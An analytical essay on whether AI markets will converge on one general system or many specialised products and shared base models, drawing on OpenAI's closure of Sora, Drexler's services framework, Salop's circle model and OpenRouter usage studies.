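Suppose a coding agent brings in $6 for every hour it uses a chip, a video app brings in $3, and each hour costs the company $2. Both products make money. But if programmers would use more chip time than the company has, every hour spent on video earns $3 less than it would on coding, so a sensible manager will close the video app.

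OpenAI seems to have made roughly this decision in 2026, when it closed Sora, its app for making and sharing short AI videos. It had launched the app on September 30, 2025, and announced the closure on March 24. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product ended on April 26. A spokesperson said the company would rather use the computing power for other purposes, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *OpenAI stopt met app voor AI-video's Sora*. City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, spoke of "hard choices" about where to use computing power. Investor.bg's *OpenAI спира видео генератора Sora* describes a note to staff in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI was concentrating on agents and on a new model.

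Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what Sora cost. Infobae's *Sora, el generador de video de OpenAI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of about $1 million a day, while Observer's *Sam Altman Resets OpenAI and Personal Priorities Ahead of High-Stakes IPO* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of roughly $15 million.

Brockman gave Kantrowitz the fullest explanation. He said the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that there would not be enough computing power even for those. He said Sora's models belong to a different branch of technology from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and that it is very hard to sustain two branches when computing power is limited. OpenAI dropped Sora but kept image generation, which people also use for fun, because image generation runs on the GPT architecture. This is the best evidence that scarcity favours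 generality in particular. It isn't conclusive, because image generation was also very popular, while Sora's downloads had fallen to about 1.1 million a month by February.

OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. Film studios had complained about copyright, Anthropic was winning business customers, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora* notes that the company gave no clear reason, although it too attributes the decision mainly to chips.

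The other closures are weaker evidence. In March, OpenAI postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, saying it had work that was a higher priority for more users, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Cancels Spicy "Adult Mode" Chatbot as Crisis Deepens*. But when it later shelved the feature indefinitely, it said it wanted to study the long-term effects. Its advisers were worried, and its system for guessing users' ages was reportedly wrong more than ten percent of the time. 爱范儿 reports that by August OpenAI had also cut back Atlas, its web browser, and moved staff and computing power to Codex, its coding application.

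In April OpenAI closed Prism, a three-month-old application for scientists, and moved the team of about ten to Codex. It said this was part of unifying its business and product strategy. Mint's *Srinivas Narayanan, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a new series of models for the life sciences, at the same time. OpenAI therefore reduced its range of products while widening its range of models, so these events don't show only consolidation.

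A shortage of chips favours whatever earns the most per chip, which need not be a general system. In 2026 that was coding agents, which happen to run on general models. If a narrow system for designing drugs earned more, companies would give it the chips instead. If the shortage ends or eases, a company can also bring back what it closed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that this is already happening. Brockman, however, expects the shortage to last. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* quotes him as saying that there will not be enough computing power in the world to meet demand. The shortage affects even favoured products. Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, reports that by November 2026 Elon Musk was complaining about the cost of his company's personal agent, and OpenAI was admitting that its own, Dots,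 needed a lot of computing power.

### What happens to the small markets

Smaller markets can remain after one system wins the largest. People still wanted AI videos after OpenAI stopped making them, and Business Today's *OpenAI kills Sora as Sam Altman bets the company on coders* names Google DeepMind and the start-ups Runway and Pika as likely to gain from its departure. If a general assistant suited 95 percent of a billion users, the other fifty million would be enough to support many companies. The one-form view would still be right about share of users, with an effective number of kinds of about 1.1.

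Defenders of the general system reply that it can serve those people too, at almost no extra cost. A company that has trained a model to answer questions about everything does not have to train it again for beekeepers. Suppose that 20,000 beekeepers would pay $30 a year for a specialised adviser if they had no alternative. An adviser that costs $300,000 a year to maintain would then bring in $600,000. But if the beekeepers already pay for a general assistant that answers most of their questions well, they may pay only $5 a year for the improvement. The adviser would then bring in only $100,000, and it would close. The specialist has to cover its fixed costs from what customers will pay for its advantage over the general system, and that advantage shrinks whenever the general system improves.

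This is a strong reply for markets like beekeeping advice, where the work resembles what general models already do, but it is much weaker for video. Once a company has trained a model, a new use may add nothing to its fixed cost, but every answer still uses chip time. Anyone who argues that companies will drop minor products to save chips can't also assume that serving minor markets is nearly free.

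A company may also decline to offer a product it has the chips and the ability to build. OpenAI could presumably make ChatGPT write erotica, but it has held back at least partly because of what that might do to its users. Adults who want an erotic chatbot will therefore get one from a company with fewer scruples or less to lose.

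## The case that varied demand will produce many kinds

One assistant can meet many different demands, so anyone who expects many kinds of AI needs to explain why being strong in one area would make a system weaker in another.

### Intelligence with many dimensions

Kelly looks for the reason in the nature of intelligence. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, rejects the idea that intelligence is a ladder that machines will climb until they are above people. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on such a ladder. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most other things. Kelly concludes that an intelligence is a set of separate abilities, each of which may be strong or weak.

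A calculator is already better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine is better at memory. Engineers will add abilities that no animal has, which will increase the number of possible combinations. Kelly lists 26 possible minds, including a slow one with an enormous memory and one that improves its owner's thinking but is useless to anyone else. He expects many hundreds of new species of thinking rather than one superhuman machine.

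Most possible machines never find a buyer, so a list of possible minds is not enough to predict that many kinds will be built. Kelly bases that prediction on trade-offs. He thinks engineers can't make a thing best in every respect at once, and he sees no evidence that thinking is an exception. A mind that did everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. If he is right, a customer who cares a lot about one ability will do better with a machine designed for it.

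Kelly's argument from cost is weaker. In theory, any computer with unlimited memory and time can carry out any computation, including whatever a brain does. Real computers have neither, so Kelly argues that a machine will think very much like a person, at a workable speed, only if it is made of something like brain tissue. Growing such tissue would be very expensive, and pregnancy already produces a human brain in nine months. But silicon machines now hold fluent conversations, so a good deal of humanlike work evidently doesn't need tissue. Even if the argument held, it would show only that machines differ from people, and they could all differ in the same way.

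Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, gave a commercial reason for variety. He argued that thinking differently is the source of innovation and wealth, so inventing new ways of thinking would be more profitable than putting cheap intelligence into every product. He also suggested that some scientific problems might need hundreds of different species of mind. That would create demand for difference itself. But a drug company wants the drug, and if one general system found it, the company would have little reason to pay for a different kind of mind as well.

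The idea of a large space of minds is much older than Kelly's essays. The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued in 1984 that this space contains many divisions, rather than a single boundary between things with minds and things without. In *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt describes AI in Darwinian terms, with "species" of narrow AI filling niches in the economy. He expects these species to multiply as more services go digital.

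Much of Shadbolt's evidence is that skills have carried over badly from one task to another. IBM's Watson system beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy* in 2011, which seemed to require broad knowledge. IBM then tried to adapt it to do a doctor's work, but the effort produced assistants for routine tasks. Shadbolt, writing a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought general AI unlikely any time soon. People now use one assistant for contracts, computer programs and recipes. These tasks still differ, but the difficulty of transferring skills between them is no longer a good reason to expect a separate kind of AI for each.

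Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He points out that a machine could outperform people even if everything Kelly says is true, since it would not need to resemble a human mind or have unlimited intelligence. He adds that "smarter than humans" can still have a meaning if intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. If intelligence does have many dimensions, he expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more of them.

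Felten is right that one system can, logically, score higher than another on every dimension, however many there are. Having more dimensions does make this less likely to happen by chance. If abilities were unrelated, a system would beat a randomly chosen rival on all of five abilities about 3 percent of the time (1/2⁵), and on all of twenty about once in a million. But abilities are related. Practice makes a ballplayer better at nearly everything on the field, and a larger network trained on more text tends to improve at many tasks together.

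Still, Felten compares professionals with an amateur. Any major-league pitcher or centre fielder would beat him at either job, and teams employ both because most pitchers are poor hitters and most centre fielders can't pitch. Machines could likewise surpass people at everything while each was worse than some other machine at most things. The many-kinds view depends only on how machines compare with one another, so a machine would refute it by being better than all other machines in every respect at the same price, but not by being better than people in every respect.

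### Specialists and generalists

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, has argued that experience favours specialists. Economists have extensively studied the gains from dividing labour, and programmers have often compared specialised algorithms with general ones. In Szabo's view, this evidence far outweighs speculation about a general machine that nobody has built.

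Sorting shows how a specialised algorithm gains its advantage. A method that sorts a million items only by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. If the items are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program can instead count how often each number occurs and write the numbers out in order, which takes about two million steps. The second method is faster because it relies on prior knowledge of the items, so it would not work for surnames.

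Stuart Armstrong (2014), who studied the dangers of general AI at Oxford, asked in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* whether a generalist might be far worse at every job than a specialist. He noted that researchers had been thinking in terms of general machines since 1956, but the programs they had played chess or drove cars and could do little else.

He also saw two ways out, though he wasn't sure that either would work. Engineers could network specialists into a generalist, or they could build a system that was good at writing a special program for each job. The discussion under his post gives the example of an expedition like Columbus's. Somebody has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money and how much inspecting the ships, and a program that is expert in one of these can't weigh it against the other. Writing a good program for any job might itself require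 general understanding.

Armstrong later added a toy model. It scores each machine on social, spatial and scientific intelligence and multiplies the three scores to get the machine's power, so a very low score on any of them is a serious handicap. He assumes that the first three machines below take equal effort to build. The last row is not his, and assumes that two specialists combine without loss.

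| Machine | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, combined badly | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |
| Two specialists, combined perfectly | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |

Multiplying abilities together favours a balanced system, but the specialist still beats the generalist. If specialists also combine as badly as Armstrong supposes, joining two of them produces a system weaker than either.

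But this result depends entirely on the assumption of equal effort. If every point of ability took the same effort instead, the specialist's 110 points, spread evenly, would make a generalist with about 37 in each ability and a power of about 49,000. Specialists win in this model only if raising one ability alone takes far less effort than raising several together, and transfer between tasks makes that less likely.

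For buyers, though, multiplying the scores is probably the wrong measure. It suits a contest where an opponent can attack the weakest point. Someone who wants help with a negotiation cares little about spatial skill and would compare only the relevant scores, 100 and 10.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the discussion, objected that evolution has not filled every niche with specialised minds. People do chemical engineering and programming, though no species evolved for either. Armstrong replied that a minimum of understanding and planning evidently achieves a lot, even in a creature that is not good at everything. A simpler explanation is consistent with most of Szabo's point. Specialised methods may be better once they exist, but they are hard to invent, so generalists do the tasks for which nobody has built a specialist.

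Creating specialised programs has become much easier since 2014. A coding agent can write the counting program described above in seconds, so somebody with a general system already gets most of the benefit of a specialised algorithm. The generalist that writes specialists has probably held up better than Armstrong's other solution. It leads to enormous numbers of specialised programs, but most people might deal only with the general system that writes them.

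### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, bases his account of advanced AI on specialised systems. He objects to the habit of treating a very capable AI as a mind with goals of its own, and starts instead from how companies develop AI and what it does for people.

The basic unit in *Reframing Superintelligence* is a service, which Rohin Shah's summary defines as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program is a service, even if it translates better than any person. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as setting an objective and searching for a system that meets it, so companies will automate those as well. Eventually, when somebody wants a new job done, one service will train a system for it or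 build one from existing services.

The whole collection can then do anything a general system could, though no part of it needs to be general. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he explains that "comprehensive" has the same role in this name as "general" has in AGI.

This argument begins with the tasks people want done. Shah illustrates it with vehicles. Manufacturers optimise racing cars for speed and buses for carrying passengers, and they don't make a generally capable vehicle. Drexler expects little demand for one AI that does everything, because a set of services will do the same work as well or better. People will still be able to buy agents, but agents will be one class of product among others. The argument also covers entertainment, since keeping someone amused is a task too.

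The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) accepted part of this argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He thought services would be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything. But he doubted that separate services could keep competing with a unified one.

One of his reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and hand the result to another that wrote the comments. Engineers can let a system learn its own internal division of labour, which usually works better than one they design. But then the parts no longer do jobs that anybody specified, and the system is more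 like a brain with its lobes than a collection of services.

Different tasks also draw on the same abilities. A lawyer and a historian both have to read closely and weigh evidence. If a thousand services each need a system that reads well, it is probably cheaper to build one and use it for all of them, especially if it can pick up a new job quickly without retraining. Ngo thinks such a system is an AGI of the usual sort rather than a service.

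Ngo expects competition to remove the people who stand between services. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or on another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them. He reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

Shah raises a related objection based on the history of deep learning. In vision and language, a single network that learns a whole job has tended to beat a chain of separately designed parts. He therefore expected services to come first, because they need less computing, and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it. In the discussion under the summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would use the services to design a general agent, or combine them into one. Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that there would be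 no point, because the services could already do whatever the agent could, but added that he didn't agree.

Events since 2019 have mostly favoured the critics. The best-known AI products are general systems, and their makers reuse one model's reading ability for thousands of jobs, much as Ngo expected. But Drexler was right that AI systems would mostly do bounded work. A user usually sets these systems a task, and they stop when they have finished it.

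Drexler's theory also leaves open how many products there will be. In the world he describes, a customer might send every request to a single service that passes it to whichever of ten thousand models suits it best, so there would be ten thousand kinds of model but only one product. Anyone who cites Drexler for the many-kinds view should therefore say that they are counting models, not the products people choose between.

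### Newer arguments for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They argue that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but they consider him good at chess only by low human standards, because it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

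They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal instead. A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns. They leave "useful" undefined and say their argument hardly depends on the definition.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that a brain is extremely general because it can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides may well be right, but the dispute matters little for the market, because customers do not want solutions to a random sample of possible problems.

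Their use of the No Free Lunch theorem has the same problem. The theorem implies that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Across all possible strings, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of guessing is right half the time. But the strings people care about, such as sentences and bank records, are full of patterns, and a method that exploits common patterns can do well on nearly all of them. In 2014, Armstrong called such theorems uninteresting for much the same reason. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a fixed supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. That is true, but people want a finite number of things done, and what a system learns for one often helps with another.

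A better argument is based on negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another. The two tasks may require opposite adjustments to the network's connections, or compete for its limited capacity. Some large models avoid this problem by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission that generality has limits. They are right, but the parts all belong to a single model, which people use as a single product.

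Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a machine that folded both proteins and laundry could match it at proteins, unless the machine became specialised internally. This exception weakens their case considerably, because a defender of the general system can accept it without changing position. Their ideal is also close to what they reject, since a system that could quickly learn any useful task would be general in the ordinary sense, and one such system might displace all the others. They believe that adaptation will require a variety of models, but they support this with analogies and earlier results rather than a new theorem or experiment.

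The other recent defence of specialists has a clearer definition of generality. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) judge generality by the number of tasks that outside users can request, so even a system with trillions of parameters is specialised if all it does is recommend videos. They prefer this to the revenue-based definition that they report from a leaked OpenAI and Microsoft document. They point out that defining generality by revenue would make Aladdin, BlackRock's investment software, much more general than language models.

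They argue that some familiar objections to specialisation apply only to people. Repeating one operation all day bores and injures a factory worker, but an algorithm can do it indefinitely. They take more trouble over an objection from statistics, Stein's paradox. Suppose somebody has one noisy measurement of each of several unrelated quantities, such as the price of tea, the height of a hill and a batting average, on scales that give every error a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But if there are *k* measurements, and *k* is at least 3, multiplying all of them by

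1 − (*k* − 2) / (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₖ²)

gives a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true values are (provided the errors are independent and follow the bell curve). With measurements of 2, 2, 1 and 1, for example, the factor is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

Learning about unrelated things together can therefore beat learning about each separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that the theorem ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The theorem also guarantees only that the total error will fall. The estimate of a particular quantity may get worse, so somebody who cares only about the hill may gain nothing.

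Their economic arguments are less convincing. Adam Smith's pin factory became more productive by dividing pin-making into eighteen operations, but Smith said that the size of the market limits how far work can be divided. A specialised model with few customers meets the same limit. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage implies that a less efficient producer can still be worth trading with if it concentrates on what it does relatively best. This works between countries because England can't put Portugal's workers to its own use. But a chip can run either a specialised model or a general one. If the general model does a job better on the same chip in the same time, the chip's owner has no reason to run the specialised one.

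They also concede that companies have good reasons to sell general products, since customers value programs more when they work together. They reply that such products concentrate market power and let one break-in endanger every customer, as in the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud. Those are reasons for society to want specialised systems, but not reasons to expect companies to make them.

Customers do pay for security, though, and that is the strongest argument for specialised systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a model that accepts longer and more varied input gives attackers more ways to manipulate it. Companies also train general models on text from all over the web, where malicious or private material is hard to find and remove. Engineers can give a specialised component access only to what its job requires. If a hospital's system for reading X-rays can't send email, nobody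 can trick it into emailing patients' records. The hospital is partly paying for a system that can't do other things, and making a general system more capable doesn't meet that need.

But the hospital could put a general model behind software that accepts only X-rays and returns only a diagnosis, and a bank could restrict the same model to scoring loan applications. Varied demand could then produce thousands of specialised products built on the same model.

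## The case for a few shared models beneath many products

The number of such products will depend largely on what it costs to create one more. A company that trains its own base model needs a huge number of customers to pay for it, while one that rents another company's model may survive on a few thousand. Proponents of the shared-base view expect this difference to shape the whole industry.

### Salop's circle

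Steven Salop (1979), in *Monopolistic Competition With Outside Goods*, showed how to calculate the number of products a market can support. He pictured customers' tastes as points spread evenly around a circle. For chatbots, the circle might run from blunt to formal to gentle to playful and back to blunt. Products are also spaced evenly around the circle. Every customer buys one product, based on its price and how close it is to what they want. Companies keep entering until the next one would lose money.

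Let the circle have a length of 1, and let *t* be the yearly cost to a customer of each unit of distance between taste and product. Nobody can be more than halfway round the circle from a product, so the worst possible mismatch costs *t*/2. There are *L* customers and *n* products, and each product has a fixed cost of *F* per year. The number of products follows in four steps:

1. Neighbouring products are 1/*n* apart. A customer at distance *x* from product A bears a total cost of *p*ᴬ + *tx* with A, and *p*ᴮ + *t*(1/*n* − *x*) with its neighbour B. The two are equal when *x* = (*p*ᴮ − *p*ᴬ + *t*/*n*) / 2*t*.
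2. A has a neighbour on each side, so if both charge the same price it sells to 2*xL* customers, or *L*(*p*ᴮ − *p*ᴬ + *t*/*n*) / *t*.
3. Each extra dollar on A's price therefore loses it *L*/*t* customers. A should stop raising its price when this loss, multiplied by its margin over running costs, equals the extra dollar it gets from everyone who stays. When all prices are equal, each product has *L*/*n* customers, and the margin comes to *t*/*n*.
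4. A product's yearly profit is its margin times its customers, less the fixed cost, or *tL*/*n*² − *F*. Companies enter until this is zero, which gives *n* = √(*tL*/*F*).

The number of products varies with the inverse square root of the fixed cost, so the fixed cost must fall to a quarter for the number to double. Each new product takes customers from the others and also forces prices down.

The figures in the table are invented. They are based on 100 million customers and a *t* of $40, so the worst mismatch costs a customer $20 a year.

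| | Each maker trains its own base | Makers rent a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per product, per year | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Number of products | 2 | 63 |
| Customers per product | 50 million | 1.6 million |
| Maker's margin per customer | $20 | $0.63 |
| Average cost of mismatch per customer | $5 | $0.16 |

If the shared base costs $1 billion a year, its owner can cover that by charging makers a rent of $10 a year for each customer. This rent, the maker's margin and the mismatch together cost a customer about $10.80 a year above running costs, compared with $25 when each maker trained its own base. Most of the saving comes from paying for one base instead of two. The effective number of products rises from 2 to 63, while the effective number of bases falls from 2 to 1.

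This result depends on *t* as much as on *F*, and AI may be lowering both. Someone who can tell a general assistant to be blunter loses little by not having a blunt one. If this flexibility reduced *t* from $40 to 40 cents, only about six products would survive on the shared base. If *t* fell by a factor of a thousand, as *F* does in the example, the number would return to two. The case for many products therefore depends on products getting cheaper to create faster than general systems get better at suiting everybody.

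Salop's assumptions also differ from the market for AI. His customers buy one product each, but a person may pay for both a coding agent and a companion system, which leaves room for more products than the formula predicts. Real tastes cluster, so companies may crowd around the popular ones and ignore the rest. The formula also requires that customers care enough about the product to buy from somebody. Salop found that when they are only just willing to buy, a rise in costs can lower prices in the long run, because some companies leave and the survivors cut their prices to reach customers further away.

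### Too many products, too few, or the wrong ones

Free entry can produce too many products. The average customer is 1/(4*n*) from the nearest product, so fixed costs and mismatch together come to *nF* + *tL*/(4*n*). This total is lowest when *n* = ½√(*tL*/*F*), which is half the number that enter. Too many enter because a new product gets much of its income by taking customers from its neighbours, which repays the maker but adds little to what customers as a whole get.

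With the invented figures, if each product needs its own base, one product would be better than two, and the second wastes about $5 per customer per year. If the products share a base, 32 would be better than 63, but the extra products waste only about 16 cents per customer. The risk of having too many products is therefore a poor reason to worry about cheap ones.

The exact factor of two also depends on Salop's assumptions. The Harvard economist Robert Barro studied a circle of shops whose customers can vary how much they buy. He concludes in one version of his paper that free entry gives roughly the right number of shops, and in another that it gives too many, at least when his approximate formula for prices is accurate.

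High fixed costs can also leave some people with nothing worth buying. Suppose a product needs its own base at $1 billion a year, and a perfect match is worth $29 a year to each customer, above running costs. Two companies would now lose $50 million each, even at their best price. A single company could make a small profit by selling to 72.5 million people at a margin of $14.50. The other 27.5 million, on the far side of the circle, would not find the product worth its price. On the shared base, all of them would have something close to what they wanted.

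The economist Joel Waldfogel argued in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) that where fixed costs are high and groups want different things, what people can buy depends on how many others share their tastes. In American radio, for example, Black and white listeners had different preferences on average, and cities with larger Black populations had more stations aimed at Black listeners. A shared base lowers the fixed cost of each product, so each needs fewer like-minded customers. At a margin of $20 per customer a year, a product with a fixed cost of $1 billion needs 50 million customers to break even in a year, while one with a fixed cost of $1 million needs 50,000.

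However, renting a base model helps an app maker only with wants it can meet cheaply by adapting that model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that most language models still don't support many languages and perform significantly worse in other languages than in English. An app maker can easily change a chatbot's manner, but teaching it a language the base model handles poorly takes much more data and training. People who want a chatbot with an unusual personality will therefore probably be well served long before speakers of less common languages.

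Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, are more concerned that companies will build the wrong products. They distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that creates new tasks for them. For example, software could track how each pupil responds to different ways of teaching and recommend one, and schools would then need more teachers to act on the advice. They cite research on "learning styles" that has not held up well, but pupils can benefit from individual attention without having fixed styles. They are particularly critical of "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace people but barely raises productivity.

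Taxes are one reason a company might buy so-so automation. Suppose that a clerk costs $50,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same work costs $52,000. If payroll taxes add $6,000 to the cost of the clerk and investment rules take $3,000 off the cost of the machine, the company saves $7,000 by buying the machine, even though it costs more before tax. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that researchers and companies tend to follow whichever approach is ahead, even if another could be more productive, and that people in Silicon Valley may admire automation for its own sake. They admit that nobody has definitive evidence that money is going to the wrong kind of AI.

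Acemoglu and Restrepo's point about following the leader applies to shared base models. If every laboratory trains its base model to finish work without help, a company that wants to assist teachers has to start from a system trained for something else. Cheap adaptation makes this easier to correct, because the company can build a tutoring product without training its own base model. But Acemoglu and Restrepo observe that schools would also need money for extra teachers, and teachers with more flexible skills, so cheaper software would remove only some of the obstacles.

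### The owners of the base

Bommasani and colleagues used the word "homogenisation" for the growing reliance of many applications on the same few models, which spreads a base model's improvements as well as its defects. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains why this reliance might make economic sense. Training a base model has a large fixed cost, adapting it to particular customers adds a cost for each version, and each use costs little. The more people use the model, the less each pays towards the training. One company can also make several models for different purposes more cheaply than several companies can make one each. Early entrants also have an advantage, and talent, data and computing power are scarce.

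Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than two could. They expect one or a few producers, with many companies in other industries adapting the models to their own needs. This is essentially the shared-base view, but only for the most capable models. They expect intense competition among the rest.

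The argument is weaker if running a model costs a lot. The OECD reports that agents use orders of magnitude more tokens per task than earlier systems, so the cost of using AI can rise even as the price per token falls. A company that spends most of its money on answering requests gains less from its size than one that spends most on training. *F* may still be enormous, but the number of customers, *L*, matters too. If *F* and *L* both grow tenfold, Salop's formula gives the same number of base models as before.

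Even when rival companies build their own base models, the models can be so alike that there are in effect only a few. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), which draws partly on Bommasani and colleagues, the leading models learn from largely overlapping text and have similar designs. It also cites early evidence that AI agents shopping on people's behalf choose more uniformly than people do, and sometimes concentrate on a few typical products. If people delegate their choices to such agents, their purchases could become more alike even if their tastes are as varied as Salop supposed.

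A more immediate problem is the power a base model's owner has over the companies that rent it. Vipra and Korinek worry that producers of base models will extend their market power into the products built on those models. Anthropic, for example, sells programmers its own coding agent, Claude Code, and also sells its models to other companies that make coding tools. Such an owner can raise its prices, keep its best model for itself or bundle its own product with something customers already use. In the invented example, a maker with 1.6 million customers could not avoid this by training its own base model, because that would cost more than $600 per customer.

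The owner has some reason to hold back, though. Together, the sixty-three makers know more about their customers than one company does, and the owner collects $10 for each customer they find. If it drives out a maker whose product it can't match, it may lose those customers altogether. It would gain most by taking over the largest and simplest markets and leaving the awkward ones to the makers. Many products would remain, but counting them would overstate the variety people actually used.

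Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much the owners of closed models can charge. A product maker that finds its supplier too expensive can switch to an open model if one is good enough. Cursor avoided depending on a single supplier by building Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Open models also have many suppliers, since any company with enough chips can offer access to them. In late 2025, customers could rent each of 14 open models from at least ten companies.

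### What the makers of AI products use

That last figure comes from the most thorough study of this market. Its best source is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Switching models there takes little effort, so usage should reflect developers' preferences fairly well.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage data for 249 large language models (LLMs) from OpenRouter's website between January and April 2025. He looked at how demand changed when companies released three new models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, but use of rival companies' models did not obviously drop. Use of two new Gemini models from Google also grew quickly without obviously displacing other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a workshop summary,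 reports the same pattern from later work by Fradkin and his coauthors.

Developers didn't all move to the best base model at each price, as we would expect if they regarded the models as interchangeable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both of the coding apps that Fradkin examined, even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 73. This would show that the models suit different wants only if programmers chose Claude for something the benchmark doesn't measure. They may also have been following a brand or using tools designed around Claude.

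Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the study to December 2025 and added records of companies' use of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They counted 651 models that had appeared on OpenRouter, from 85 makers. Only ten of these makers sold closed models, the same number as in April, and the other 75 released open ones. The count of models overstates the number of base models, because it includes adapted models and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

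Usage was much more concentrated, with the largest maker's share ranging from 25 to 50 percent during 2025. The effective number of makers was between 2 and 4 when that share was half, and at least 4 when it was a quarter. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point, and none of the ten models that accounted for about 60 percent of usage in December existed in February.

Demirer and colleagues also measured concentration within each type of use, with an index equal to 10,000 times the sum of squared shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of models. Translation had an index close to 8,000, or about 1.3 effective models. Programming, health and marketing were between 3,000 and 5,000, or 2 to 3.3 effective models. The market as a whole was less concentrated than the typical category, because different models led in different categories. This is good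 evidence that varied uses support several shared models, even if each use needs only one or two.

Grouping the models by maker barely changed the figures, probably because each maker has one main model for each purpose. Demirer and colleagues instead take the small change as a sign that the models used for a given purpose often come from the same maker. That seems unlikely, because merging two large shares would raise the index noticeably.

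Price explains part of the variety. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while translation and role-play ran on much weaker ones. About 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower on an index of benchmark results, while the best model scored above 0.7. Most use was therefore behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected competition rather than monopoly. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar measured ability but had only about a quarter of use in December, so low prices alone evidently don't persuade most developers to switch.

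More recent figures also suggest that there is no single winner so far. The OECD finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price has risen from two to eight over three years. A model usually holds such a lead for only a few months. Still, the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because the same large companies often supply the base model, the cloud service and the final product. Concentration can be greater in the hardware beneath the models. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most of these models run, so products built on different models might still depend on the same hardware supplier.

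OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly, and they overrepresent young technology companies. Programming made up nearly half of recent use, and role-play about 15 percent. A study of hospitals or banks might find different preferences.

The evidence on whether customers use several models at once is mixed. Fradkin found that two coding apps and two chat apps each used a mixture of models. One of the chat apps, SillyTavern, relied mostly on DeepSeek and Claude, with many less popular models making up the rest, while the other, Shapes Inc, mainly used cheap, fast ones. But an app whose users each stick to one model would look the same in this data as an app whose users switch all the time.

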